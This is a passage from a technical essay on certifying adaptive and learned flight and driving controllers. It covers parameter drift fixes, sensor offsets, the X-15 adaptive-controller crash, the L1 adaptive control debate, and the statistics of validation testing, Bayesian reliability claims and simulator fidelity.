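A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) gives a version for nonlinear systems, in which the parameters stay frozen until the error measure exceeds a chosen threshold. In the wind example, a dead zone of D/a = 0.5 prevents the drift but leaves the drone with a deviation of 0.5, whereas the drifting controller got down to 0.045 before it failed. Engineers need a bound on the wind to set the dead zone. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) is more recent work on when to stop adapting.

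With leakage, the update law constantly pulls the estimate back towards zero: θ̂′ = γex − σθ̂, where σ is a small positive number. Repeating the earlier calculation now gives

V′ ≤ −min(a, σ)·V + σθ²/(2γ) + D²/(2a)

so V, and with it both errors, settles below a fixed level. But that level contains θ², the square of the number that nobody knows. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies this as the method's weakness: the error that remains is proportional to the size of the unknown parameter, so engineers can't state it beforehand. The pull towards zero also means that θ̂ is no longer a reliable estimate of θ.

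Projection puts a hard cap on the estimate. Hussain and colleagues proved that this keeps everything bounded, for any command, in systems with one state variable and a class of missing dynamics that includes Rohrs's. But the cap is hard to choose. In the wind example it has to be below 15.2, and an engineer can only work that out by knowing the motor lag, which the model omits. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the limit. One suggestion there is to run several experiments without projection and see how far the parameters move. That seems reasonable on a test stand, but on an aircraft it means flying without the protection to find out where to set the limit.

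The adaptive controller therefore needs declared bounds on the wind and on θ, much like the fixed one. It may cope with a far wider range, which is useful, but the certificate still has to state that range. A guarantee that the deviation is bounded is also weak, because a bound of 400 m would satisfy it even though the drone's corridor ends at 50 m.

### Thirty metres off with no measured error

All of these proofs assume that the controller measures the state x correctly, which is the most important assumption for degraded conditions. Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, call the assumption of a measurable state "overly restrictive".

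Let x now be the drone's sideways distance, in metres, from the centre line of its route. Position doesn't feed back on itself, so the true θ is 0, although the controller still estimates it. Suppose the position sensor reads 30 m too far to the right, so its reading is y = x + 30. The offset is constant, so the reading changes at the same rate as the position, and y′ = x′ = u. This is the equation the proof requires, so the proof is valid for y and shows that y shrinks to zero. The drone therefore settles 30 m to the left of the centre line, at x = −30.

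The measured error is then zero, so the estimate has stopped changing. With the permitted 8 m of tracking error added, the drone can be 38 m from its centre line.

Better tuning can't help, because the readings are the same whether the drone is on its route with a good sensor or 30 m to the left with this faulty one. Any fixed, adaptive or learned controller that receives only those readings has to issue the same commands in both cases. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a second sensor with a different weakness.

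### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an early adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. Its designers wanted the gains as high as possible at every speed and altitude, because high gains made the aircraft respond crisply. The MH-96 monitored its output for oscillation in the frequency range where instability would appear. When it detected oscillation, it lowered the gains, and otherwise it raised them. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, or higher, especially during re-entry.

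On 15 November 1967 an X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes the sequence of events, based largely on the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and by its peak altitude of 266,000 feet the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of the flight path. It then entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but came out in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 adaptive controller then went into a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet.

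To test an explanation, Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller, modeling the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. The simulated X-15 drifted to about 15 degrees, departed from its path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, and its controller oscillated. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking that preceded the drift, or the pilot's recovery from the spin. The researchers attribute the recovery to techniques beyond their simulated controller.

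They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof, and the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller, which goes well beyond what the experiment showed. The simulated fault was a loss of control effectiveness, which the new design already models, along with limits on how far the surfaces can move. The simulation also left out sensor dynamics. The result is good evidence that a modern controller can handle this fault, but little evidence about how it would handle faults that were not modelled.

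Later work at NASA suggests that such faults mattered. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data to analyse electrical, flight-control and instrument failures together. They found that these failures affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion, and they also blamed oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues write in a NASA technical memorandum that the wider review was meant to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems failed. An authority that certified only the MH-96, even with a flawless proof, would have missed the wrong instrument readings and the pilot's response to them.

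### L1 adaptive control

Engineers have a reason to adapt quickly because, under the bound |e| ≤ |φ(0)|/√γ, raising γ from 1 to 100 reduces the largest possible early error by a factor of ten. But fast adaptation produces rapid, jerky commands that motors can't follow. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021), in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models*, write that conventional model-reference controllers lose their robustness guarantees when they adapt fast, and so suit only slow changes.

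L1 adaptive control is an attempt to have both. A predictor forecasts the aircraft's state, and the difference between forecast and measurement drives a very fast estimate of what has changed. A low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones, stands between that estimate and the motors. For the simple model above, with r = 0, the command follows

u′ = −k(u + (θ̂ + a)x)

where k sets how quickly the command may change. Its proponents claim guaranteed limits on the error from the first moment onwards, and a guaranteed tolerance for some delay in the control loop. Those guarantees assume that the uncertain parameters and disturbances lie in known, bounded sets.

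*Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists successful flight tests of L1 on NASA's AirSTAR (a 5.5 percent scale model of a transport aircraft), a Learjet operated by Calspan, and drones. The Learjet had a pilot on board.

Ortega and Panteley argue that the adaptation in L1 does no useful work, and their argument takes two lines for the simple model. Rearranging x′ = θx + u gives u + (θ + a)x = x′ + ax. Putting this into the filter equation gives

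u′ = −k(x′ + ax) − kφx

The first part contains no estimate and no θ. Integrated over time, it is a standard proportional-integral (PI) controller, which reacts to the present error and to its accumulated total. An engineer can set its gains, k and ka, without knowing θ. Only the last term is adaptive, and Ortega and Panteley prove that φx goes to zero as long as the signals stay bounded. L1 then converges to the fixed PI controller, which can be built without adaptation. They also prove that if this PI controller can't stabilise the aircraft, L1 can't either. In the simple model, the PI controller is stable only when k is larger than θ, so choosing the filter still requires knowing how large θ can get.

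L1's developers had conceded part of this. According to Ortega and Panteley, Kharisov, Hovakimyan and others wrote in the abstract of a 2011 paper that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". Kharisov and colleagues still considered the two designs fundamentally different, because the linear one has to invert the desired dynamics and L1's estimator only approximates that inverse. Ortega and Panteley consider the paper's equivalence unproven because its derivation neglects starting conditions that can matter in a nonlinear system.

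*Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), a power engineering paper, also defends L1. It argues that one critique puts the filter in the wrong place, and that L1 bounds the gap between actual and ideal commands, which standard adaptive control doesn't do during the early transient. It agrees with another criticism, that very large adaptation gains produce equations that ordinary software struggles to solve. The solver can fail or generate spurious high-frequency signals, although the filter should weaken these signals before they reach the motors.

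Some later changes to L1 match these objections, which may have prompted them. Ortega and Panteley pointed out that L1's early error bounds require the predictor to start from the aircraft's exact state. Snyder and colleagues analyse what happens when it starts from a different state, and use an update law that is easier to compute.

The flight tests can't settle the dispute. Ortega and Panteley find it unsurprising that L1 works in some applications, because PI controllers are robust and cancel constant disturbances. Flying the plain PI controller in the same aircraft, with the same gains and faults, would distinguish between the two accounts better than another successful L1 flight. The critique is good news for certifiers, because if an L1 controller behaves like a fixed linear one, engineers can analyse it like one.

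### Certifying parameters that change in flight

For a fixed controller, engineers can calculate how much the gain or delay may increase before the aircraft becomes unstable. This margin is constant for a given flight condition, so they can check conditions one at a time. An adaptive controller's margin also depends on what has happened since takeoff. In the wind example, the gain could rise about eightfold at the start before the drone became unstable. Half an hour later, in the same wind and with the same software, it could rise by only a third. Two tests under identical conditions can therefore give different results, so an inspector has to cover possible histories as well as possible conditions.

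Wagner, Henrion and Hromčík (2020), in *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation*, write that the main barrier to using model-reference adaptive controllers was that the US Federal Aviation Administration had no formal procedure for validating them. The best available practice, they write, was to search for worst-case operating points within the flight envelope, which left large areas unexplored when uncertainty was high.

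In *Measures and LMIs for Lateral F-16 MRAC Validation* (2020), the same three researchers tried to prove that an F-16 fighter would end up within about 3 degrees of its commanded attitude after 10 seconds, from any starting state in a given box. They used a model of the aircraft's rolling and yawing motion in which the control surfaces lose 80 percent of their effect beyond a certain roll angle. The aircraft alone needs four variables, but the adaptive version needs nine because the proof must also include the adaptive parameter and the reference model.

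When the loss of control started at 57 degrees of roll, both the ordinary controller and the adaptive one passed. Establishing this took 13 seconds of computation for the ordinary controller and about 20 minutes for the adaptive one. A tighter bound on the adaptive controller's error took three days. When the loss started at 18 degrees, the ordinary controller failed from about 2 percent of the starting states in a simulation study, but the adaptive controller still tracked well. A hundred random simulations would miss all of those failures about 13 percent of the time.

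These results favour adaptation, at least for this fault, but they apply to a simplified controller. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers let only the ailerons adapt, modelled the aircraft with polynomials and approximated part of the reference trajectory. A certifier would have to accept each of these simplifications, and the results cover only one 10-second manoeuvre.

*Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a system can be provably stable without being guaranteed to stay within an operational limit. The paper's adaptive controller has a proof that its tracking and estimation errors go to zero. The requirement was that the position never stray more than one unit from the reference during a run. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because an error that eventually vanishes can be large beforehand. A mathematical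 certificate for the one-unit limit did exist, but it was so conservative that an operator relying on it would have to rule out 35 percent of the conditions that were in fact safe.

Quindlen and colleagues ran 250 simulations and trained a classifier to predict which combinations of two unknown parameters were safe. They chose each new batch of simulations mainly near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, where a result would change the classifier most. The classifier was wrong on 2.6 percent of 36,400 combinations, and half of those errors labelled an unsafe combination safe. Penalising that kind of error more heavily eliminated it but raised the total error rate to 9.5 percent. They could count the errors only because the system took little enough computation to simulate at every combination. With a more realistic model, an engineer would have only a validation sample, and finding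 no unsafe combinations labelled safe in 250 cases would still allow an error rate of up to about 1.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Song and colleagues analyzed L1 with reachability analysis, which computes a region containing every state the system can reach. They checked a simulated quadrotor whose mass varied within known bounds. The computed region stayed closer to the planned path with L1 than without it, and performance remained reasonably good when they delayed the commands by up to 60 milliseconds. The work was at an early stage, and the tool's guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. They knew of no earlier formal verification of L1's error bounds, even though L1 had already flown on a piloted jet.

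### Training on bad conditions

A learned controller's parameters are usually fixed after training, so its gains don't drift and engineers can test the same version that will fly, at least until the next update. But a neural network with thousands or millions of parameters has no short Lyapunov proof like the one for x′ = θx + u, so the evidence has to come mostly from experiments.

Robust training takes two main forms. Engineers can draw random conditions, such as different winds, payloads and sensor noise, and minimise the average error over the draws. Or they can search at each training step for the most harmful condition and train on that. The first goal resembles the probabilistic claim in a certificate and the second resembles the worst-case claim, but training towards a goal doesn't prove that the system meets it. A low average error over the training conditions doesn't bound the failure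 rate on the route, and the search may have missed worse conditions.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested a more explicit approach to safety. Safe reinforcement learning trains a driving policy by trial and error to earn rewards while keeping a separate penalty, here for collisions and leaving the road, below a limit on average. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy that meets it may still crash. Keswani and Bhattacharyya gave the policies an extra input, a learned forecast of how many steps remained before the next violation.

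They trained policies with five algorithms, with and without the forecast, and tested each policy on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's dataset and 1,000 from the NuPlan dataset. A simulator replayed the scenes, and the other vehicles reacted to the policy's car.

| Training algorithm | Waymo, without forecast | Waymo, with | NuPlan, without | NuPlan, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
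| CPO | 2.00 | 1.52 | 3.26 | 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 | 1.22 | 2.49 | 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 | 1.25 | 3.24 | 2.75 |

The figures are average safety costs per scene, and lower is better. On Waymo's scenes, the forecast cut the cost for four of the five algorithms. On NuPlan's, it more than doubled the cost for two, including one whose cost had fallen by more than a third on Waymo's. So a certifier couldn't give a system credit simply for being trained with safety forecasts. Even the best policy on Waymo's scenes left the road in 9 percent of them.

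Keswani and Bhattacharyya also added random noise to the simulated lidar readings, testing 500 scenes at each noise level, and found that the forecasts made the policies more resistant to the noise. This result doesn't carry over to a steady offset, because an offset doesn't cancel from one reading to the next as random errors partly do.

Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, address missing and corrupted inputs more directly. Their model predicts how a robot will move and estimates which inputs influence which parts of the motion. An actuator typically affects only the joints connected to it, so a bad signal from one joint shouldn't spoil the predictions for the others. An ordinary network can mix every input into every output, so one bad signal can affect all its predictions. Because the data rarely identify one correct set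 of influences, the model assigns a probability to each influence and samples from them whenever it makes a prediction. They tested it on robot arms and mobile robots, in simulation and in reality, and report that it handled corrupted inputs and altered surroundings better than existing methods. These results compare it with other models, whereas a certificate would need a failure rate over a stated range of faults.

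Some systems keep learning after takeoff, which brings back the problem of changing parameters. In NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, an aircraft starts with little more than a guess at its own aerodynamics and builds a better model in the air. Snyder and colleagues describe flight tests on a fixed-wing drone in which an L1 controller was meant to keep the aircraft stable while it learned. Stabilization can conflict with learning, because the software has to disturb the aircraft with small movements of the control surfaces to learn how it responds. In simulation, a controller that suppressed disturbances too well left the software with too little to learn from. L1 theory bounds the aircraft's behaviour during learning, provided that the true dynamics stay within assumed limits. In the flight tests, a human pilot handled takeoff and landing by remote control. The pilot also flew the drone through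 various conditions, including stalls, before switching on the autonomous mode, in which it flew back and forth between two waypoints.

Training could not correct the drone's 30 m offset if the position sensor were its only source, because the network would receive identical readings in both cases. If the drone also had a camera, engineers could add random offsets to the position readings during training so that the network learned to compare the two sources. The operator could then measure how often the network catches a 30 m error, and how often it raises a false alarm over terrain with as few landmarks as the sand where Ingenuity's navigation failed.

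## How much can validation testing show?

The most direct way to measure how often the delivery drone leaves its corridor after losing satellite positioning is to cut off the positioning many times and count the breaches. The operator doesn't need a model of the aircraft or a proof about its controller, so the same test works for fixed, adaptive and learned systems. However, the number of trials needed grows quickly as the permitted failure probability shrinks.

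### 2,995 clean outages

Call each loss of satellite positioning an outage, and let p be the share of outages in which the drone breaches its corridor. If the outages are independent, the probability of n in a row without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The authority wants a drone at or above the permitted p to pass only rarely, which at confidence C means with probability at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

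Taking logarithms gives the number of clean trials, rounded up:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For at most one breach in 1,000 outages at 95 percent confidence, n is 2,995. At this confidence, 3/p is a good approximation.

If one flight in 500 meets an outage, the operator would have to make about 1.5 million ordinary flights to collect 2,995 outages. It can instead cause them by switching off the satellite receiver in flight, a method called fault injection. At 60 seconds each, 2,995 outages take about 50 hours, so a small test programme could test this claim. Testing a limit of one breach in a million would take 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous flying by one drone.

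Staged outages have to resemble natural ones. Tall buildings can block satellite signals and also produce strong gusts, so natural outages may come mostly where the flying is hardest. Suppose the drone breaches in one outage in 200 between tower blocks and one in 10,000 elsewhere. If the operator stages 5 percent of its outages between tower blocks, it will measure an average breach rate of about one in 2,900. If 60 percent of natural outages happen there, the true rate is about one in 330, three times the limit.

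### One failure, or eight conditions

Good drones often fail a test that allows no breaches. A drone that breaches once in 10,000 outages is ten times better than the limit, but it has a 26 percent chance of at least one breach in 2,995 trials. An operator can plan for this by allowing one breach, in which case n must satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

and the test grows to 4,742 trials. The operator has to choose this plan before starting. If it aims for 2,995 clean trials, sees one breach and only then decides to continue to 4,742, a drone exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

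Engineers will also want to fix whatever caused the breach, and the fixed drone will differ from the one tested in the earlier trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

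The number of conditions matters even more than the number of failures. Suppose trials vary by gusts (light or strong), ground (open or built-up) and air temperature (warm or cold), which makes eight conditions. If the operator spreads 2,995 trials without a breach evenly over them, each condition gets about 374, which supports a limit of only about one breach in 125 trials for any single condition. A drone could breach that often in strong gusts over built-up ground in cold air, never breach elsewhere, and still average one breach in 1,000 trials across all eight.

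Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in every condition takes 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 trials without a failure, or about 400 hours without satellites. That is enough if a failure in any condition means the drone gets no certificate at all. If the authority would approve conditions one by one, a drone that fails too often has eight chances to be wrongly approved, and keeping the total risk of a wrong approval at 5 percent takes 5,073 failure-free trials per condition.

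### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the American research institute RAND, applies the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

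| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

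The bottom row is for cars that really are 20 percent safer, and its mileages give the developer an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it. If the cars are only 5 percent safer, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock consider even these numbers optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013.

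The time estimates depend heavily on fleet size. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, took figures from Waymo's reports that add up to about 39 million driverless miles in three cities in 2024. A large operator can therefore realistically reach the smallest of RAND's figures for deaths.

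But a company with 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has already deployed them. Kalra acknowledged this and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test, and that overly strict standards might prevent it. That is a reasonable argument for introducing the cars gradually, but it doesn't help an authority that has to decide before deployment, or one that wants evidence about a particular condition. If one mile in 100 is foggy, driving 275 million miles in fog would take 27.5 billion miles in total.

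### Once in a billion hours

Aviation sets much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows engineers to test more than ten copies.

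Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by asking what can be predicted from a clean record. If an observer with no prior opinion sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be clean is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. To get even odds of a billion clean hours, the observer must first see a billion clean hours. The aviation target is less extreme than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that one critical system meeting it still has about a 10 percent chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

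Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement is not a practical way to reach the aviation target, because testing finds the frequent faults first and the rare ones take much longer to appear. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

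Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs per hour of real operation and can be tested on each one quickly. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and testers can't reduce that rate. A system that receives one input a month, each testable in a tenth of a second, could in theory meet the same target after 16 days of testing. The drone's response to outages is closer to the second case, which is why fault injection shortens its test so much. Testing can therefore support a modest limit on failures per outage, but not an aviation-style limit on failures per flying hour.

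### Giving credit for what engineers already know

All of these calculations ignore what engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor states a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and then updates it according to how likely the test results would be at each rate. However, few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer.

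Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a target rate ε, the assessor's confidence θ that the system already meets it, and a lowest rate that any real system could achieve. The method then uses the prior that is least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with these inputs.

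For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ, the failure rate is exactly ε, since any better rate would explain the clean record more easily. With probability 1 − θ, it lies just above the permitted p, because a bad system of that kind is the likeliest to get through a test unnoticed. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim:

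C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For small rates, solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's problem with a target 100 times better than human drivers. An assessor who was 90 percent confident that the cars met the target would need 69 million miles without a death, against RAND's 275 million. With 10 percent confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. The formula puts the break-even point just under 50 percent. (The two kinds of confidence differ, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. RAND's 95 percent limits how often a bad car would pass, while the Bayesian 95 percent is the probability that the claim is true.)

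For the drone, with a target of one breach in 100,000 outages, 90 percent prior confidence that it meets the target cuts the test from 2,995 clean trials to 755, and 10 percent raises it to 5,191. This method never supports a claim stronger than the target, however many clean trials the drone completes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 percent on the record of similar systems, failure-free simulation, and verification of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only has to stop the car. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of strong priors. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, they put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight comparable projects, each observed long enough to know that it met its target. Few developers of autonomous systems are likely to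 have such a record.

A single failure also adds far more testing under this method, and can cancel out the reduction that a strong prior provides. For one claim about deaths per mile, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car with one death on its record needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under an ordinary prior that treats all rates as equally likely. This is because the least favourable prior changes after a failure to put the assessor's 90 percent on a nearly perfect car, which would be very unlikely to have a death on its record. For the drone, if the best achievable rate is one breach in ten million outages, a single breach raises the requirement from 755 trials to about 10,000.

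Zhao and colleagues also worked out how far a driving record carries over to a new city or software version. After 69 million miles without a death in city A, an assessor who is certain that city B is no more dangerous needs no test miles there. One who is 99 percent sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80 percent sure needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million for city A because the assessor has no direct confidence in the target for B, only a belief about how the two cities compare. A manufacturer that tests in summer and deploys in winter faces the same calculation.

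### Failures that come in clusters

All the figures so far are valid only if the trials are independent, which is doubtful in degraded conditions because trials on the same day share the same weather. If the operator stages its 2,995 outages over 30 days and the day's weather alone determines whether the drone breaches, it has only 30 independent observations. If no breaches occur, the operator can then conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than 9.5 percent of days have weather that causes one. In practice, weather will only partly determine the outcome, so the trials are equivalent to somewhere between 30 and 2,995 independent observations.

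Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give other reasons why failures cluster. An aircraft may fly into a stretch of turbulence, or one error may corrupt the software's memory and make the next more likely. Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference with a second unknown, the probability that one failure immediately follows another.

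Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can lose confidence as clean trials accumulate, and that a system with some failures on its record can deserve more confidence than one with none. The likely reason is that a long clean run could mean either that the system is reliable or that its failures come in clusters and the test has not yet reached one. Isolated failures are evidence against clustering. In other scenarios, they found that assuming independence does support conservative claims, so an assessor has to check the particular case. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, even the slightest correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

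Tests also have to represent the conditions an agent will face in use, so passing them before deployment does not establish a limit on the effects of deliberate interference that begins afterwards.

### Covering the situations

Engineers can run only a limited number of trials, so they want to avoid using them all on easy cases. Scenario coverage and situation coverage measure how many situations on a list the tests have included. Shahbeigi and colleagues, for example, built a grid of camera problems that contains 252 situations if only one of its five groups varies at a time. They use the grid to write requirements rather than to generate tests. Each row defines a set of conditions under which, say, the software must detect pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away.

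A tester could run each of the same grid's 252 situations once. That would probably reveal crude failures, such as software that never detects pedestrians through a scratched lens. But one successful trial in a situation shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate there is below 95 percent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 in every situation would take about 755,000 trials in total, all without a failure.

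Coverage also depends on which factors the list's writers chose to include. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave out factors that only slow the camera or drop frames, because these don't alter the content of an image. But in Lee and Zhang's drawer-opening robot, delayed images disrupted the ranking of plans far more than low light did. The underlying list also omits corner cases such as reflections that make an object appear twice. A tester could therefore report full coverage of this grid without testing delayed images or these corner cases.

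Mechanical engineers can often skip the middle of a test grid and test only the extremes, since a beam that holds two tonnes will also hold one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, which lacks that kind of continuity and often has no clear measure of stress. If a drone copes with 15 m/s gusts, its motors are strong enough for 12 m/s, but its software could still contain a rule that misfires only at 12 m/s.

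### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Engineers can run hundreds of thousands of trials in simulation, but if they simulate ordinary flights at random, nearly all will be uneventful. They therefore focus the simulator on scenarios where failure is more likely. Whether they can estimate a failure rate from the results depends on how they select those scenarios.

Quindlen and colleagues used targeted simulations to map safe and unsafe conditions. Their map contains no probabilities, because they assume that the conditions completely determine whether a run passes. If 2 percent of the map is unsafe, the failure rate could still be 20 percent, because a fifth of the drone's outages may happen under those conditions. To get a failure rate, the operator has to weight each part of the map by how often its conditions occur.

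Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way to make the system fail. A search algorithm controls the disturbances, such as the gust at each second of an outage. Its reward rises when it causes a breach or comes close to one, and falls with each improbable gust. Over many simulated runs, it learns to find sequences of disturbances that are both dangerous and plausible, which gives engineers specific failures to fix.

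The failure rate is the combined probability of every sequence that ends in failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the worst sequence the search finds. The search might find a breach with a probability of one in ten million per outage, while 10,000 less likely sequences, each with a probability of one in 100 million, add up to one in 10,000. Finding no failure doesn't bound the rate either, since the algorithm may have searched badly.

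Importance sampling is designed to estimate the rate. Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in real operation. The tester draws conditions from a different distribution q(x), which makes dangerous ones more common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

F is 1 if a run ends in a breach and 0 otherwise. A failure in conditions that the tester made 500 times more common counts as 1/500 of a failure.

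Suppose one outage in 1,000 coincides with a particular gust pattern, and the drone breaches in 10 percent of those outages and never otherwise. The true breach rate is then one in 10,000 outages. Ordinary simulation takes about a million runs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value. If the tester instead puts the gust pattern into half of all runs and weights each breach by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, about 1,900 runs give the same precision, less than 1/500 as many.

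The saving depends on the tester having guessed correctly where the failures are. If the drone also breaches in one calm outage in 2,000, because of a fault nobody suspected, the true rate is six times higher. There is about a 62 percent chance that none of the 950 calm runs would show such a breach, and the estimate would then stay near one in 10,000 with a misleadingly small error bar. The weights also depend on f, so if the gust pattern is twice as common as the tester believes, the estimate is half what it should be.

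Dense reinforcement learning automates part of the choice of q for driving tests. It trains simulated road users to create dangerous encounters, learning only from the moments that affect whether a crash occurs. If the results are weighted correctly, they can still be used to estimate a crash rate. But this is the crash rate in the simulator, and a faster search doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

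### Is simulated fog anything like fog?

By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. With roughly 500 simulated miles for every real one, a small error in the simulator can matter more than any amount of extra simulation. Such tests rely on simulated fog, glare or signal loss affecting the system as the real thing would, and there are good reasons not to take this for granted.

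Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. An object's contrast falls roughly as e^(−βd), where d is its distance and β describes how thick the fog is. With β at 0.03 per metre, a car keeps 74 percent of its contrast at 10 m and 5 percent at 100 m. If testers simulate fog by blending the whole image evenly with grey until half the contrast remains, the picture looks foggy to a person, but objects at 10 m lose too much contrast and objects at 100 m, where a fast car needs to see, keep far too much. Software that passes tests on these images could easily fail on a real foggy road.

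How an error varies over time can matter as much as its size. The drone's constant accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s² adds up to 4 m of drift in 20 seconds. If a simulator instead adds a fresh random error of typically 0.02 m/s² to each of 100 readings a second, the errors mostly cancel and the typical drift is about 10 cm. Both could be described as "an accelerometer error of 0.02 m/s²", but the simulator with random errors understates the drone's drift by a factor of about 40.

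The obvious check is to repeat simulated trials in reality under matching conditions. For each real breach, the simulator either also shows a breach or wrongly shows the drone staying inside its corridor, so the real breach rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of these wrong passes. But showing with 95 percent confidence that wrong passes happen in fewer than one outage in 1,000 takes 2,995 matched real outages without a wrong pass. Those flights would nearly prove the claim without the simulator.

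Engineers need far fewer flights to check a simulator if they compare measurements instead of passes and failures. If they record the drift in 30 real outages, they can estimate its average to within about a third of the typical variation between flights. A simulator that predicts 10 cm of drift when the aircraft drifts by metres would fail this check almost immediately. But engineers can learn very little from those 30 flights about the one outage in 1,000 in which the drone leaves its corridor. For such rare outages, the simulator extrapolates from its model of the sensors and the wind, and engineers have to justify that model by measuring both directly.

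## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

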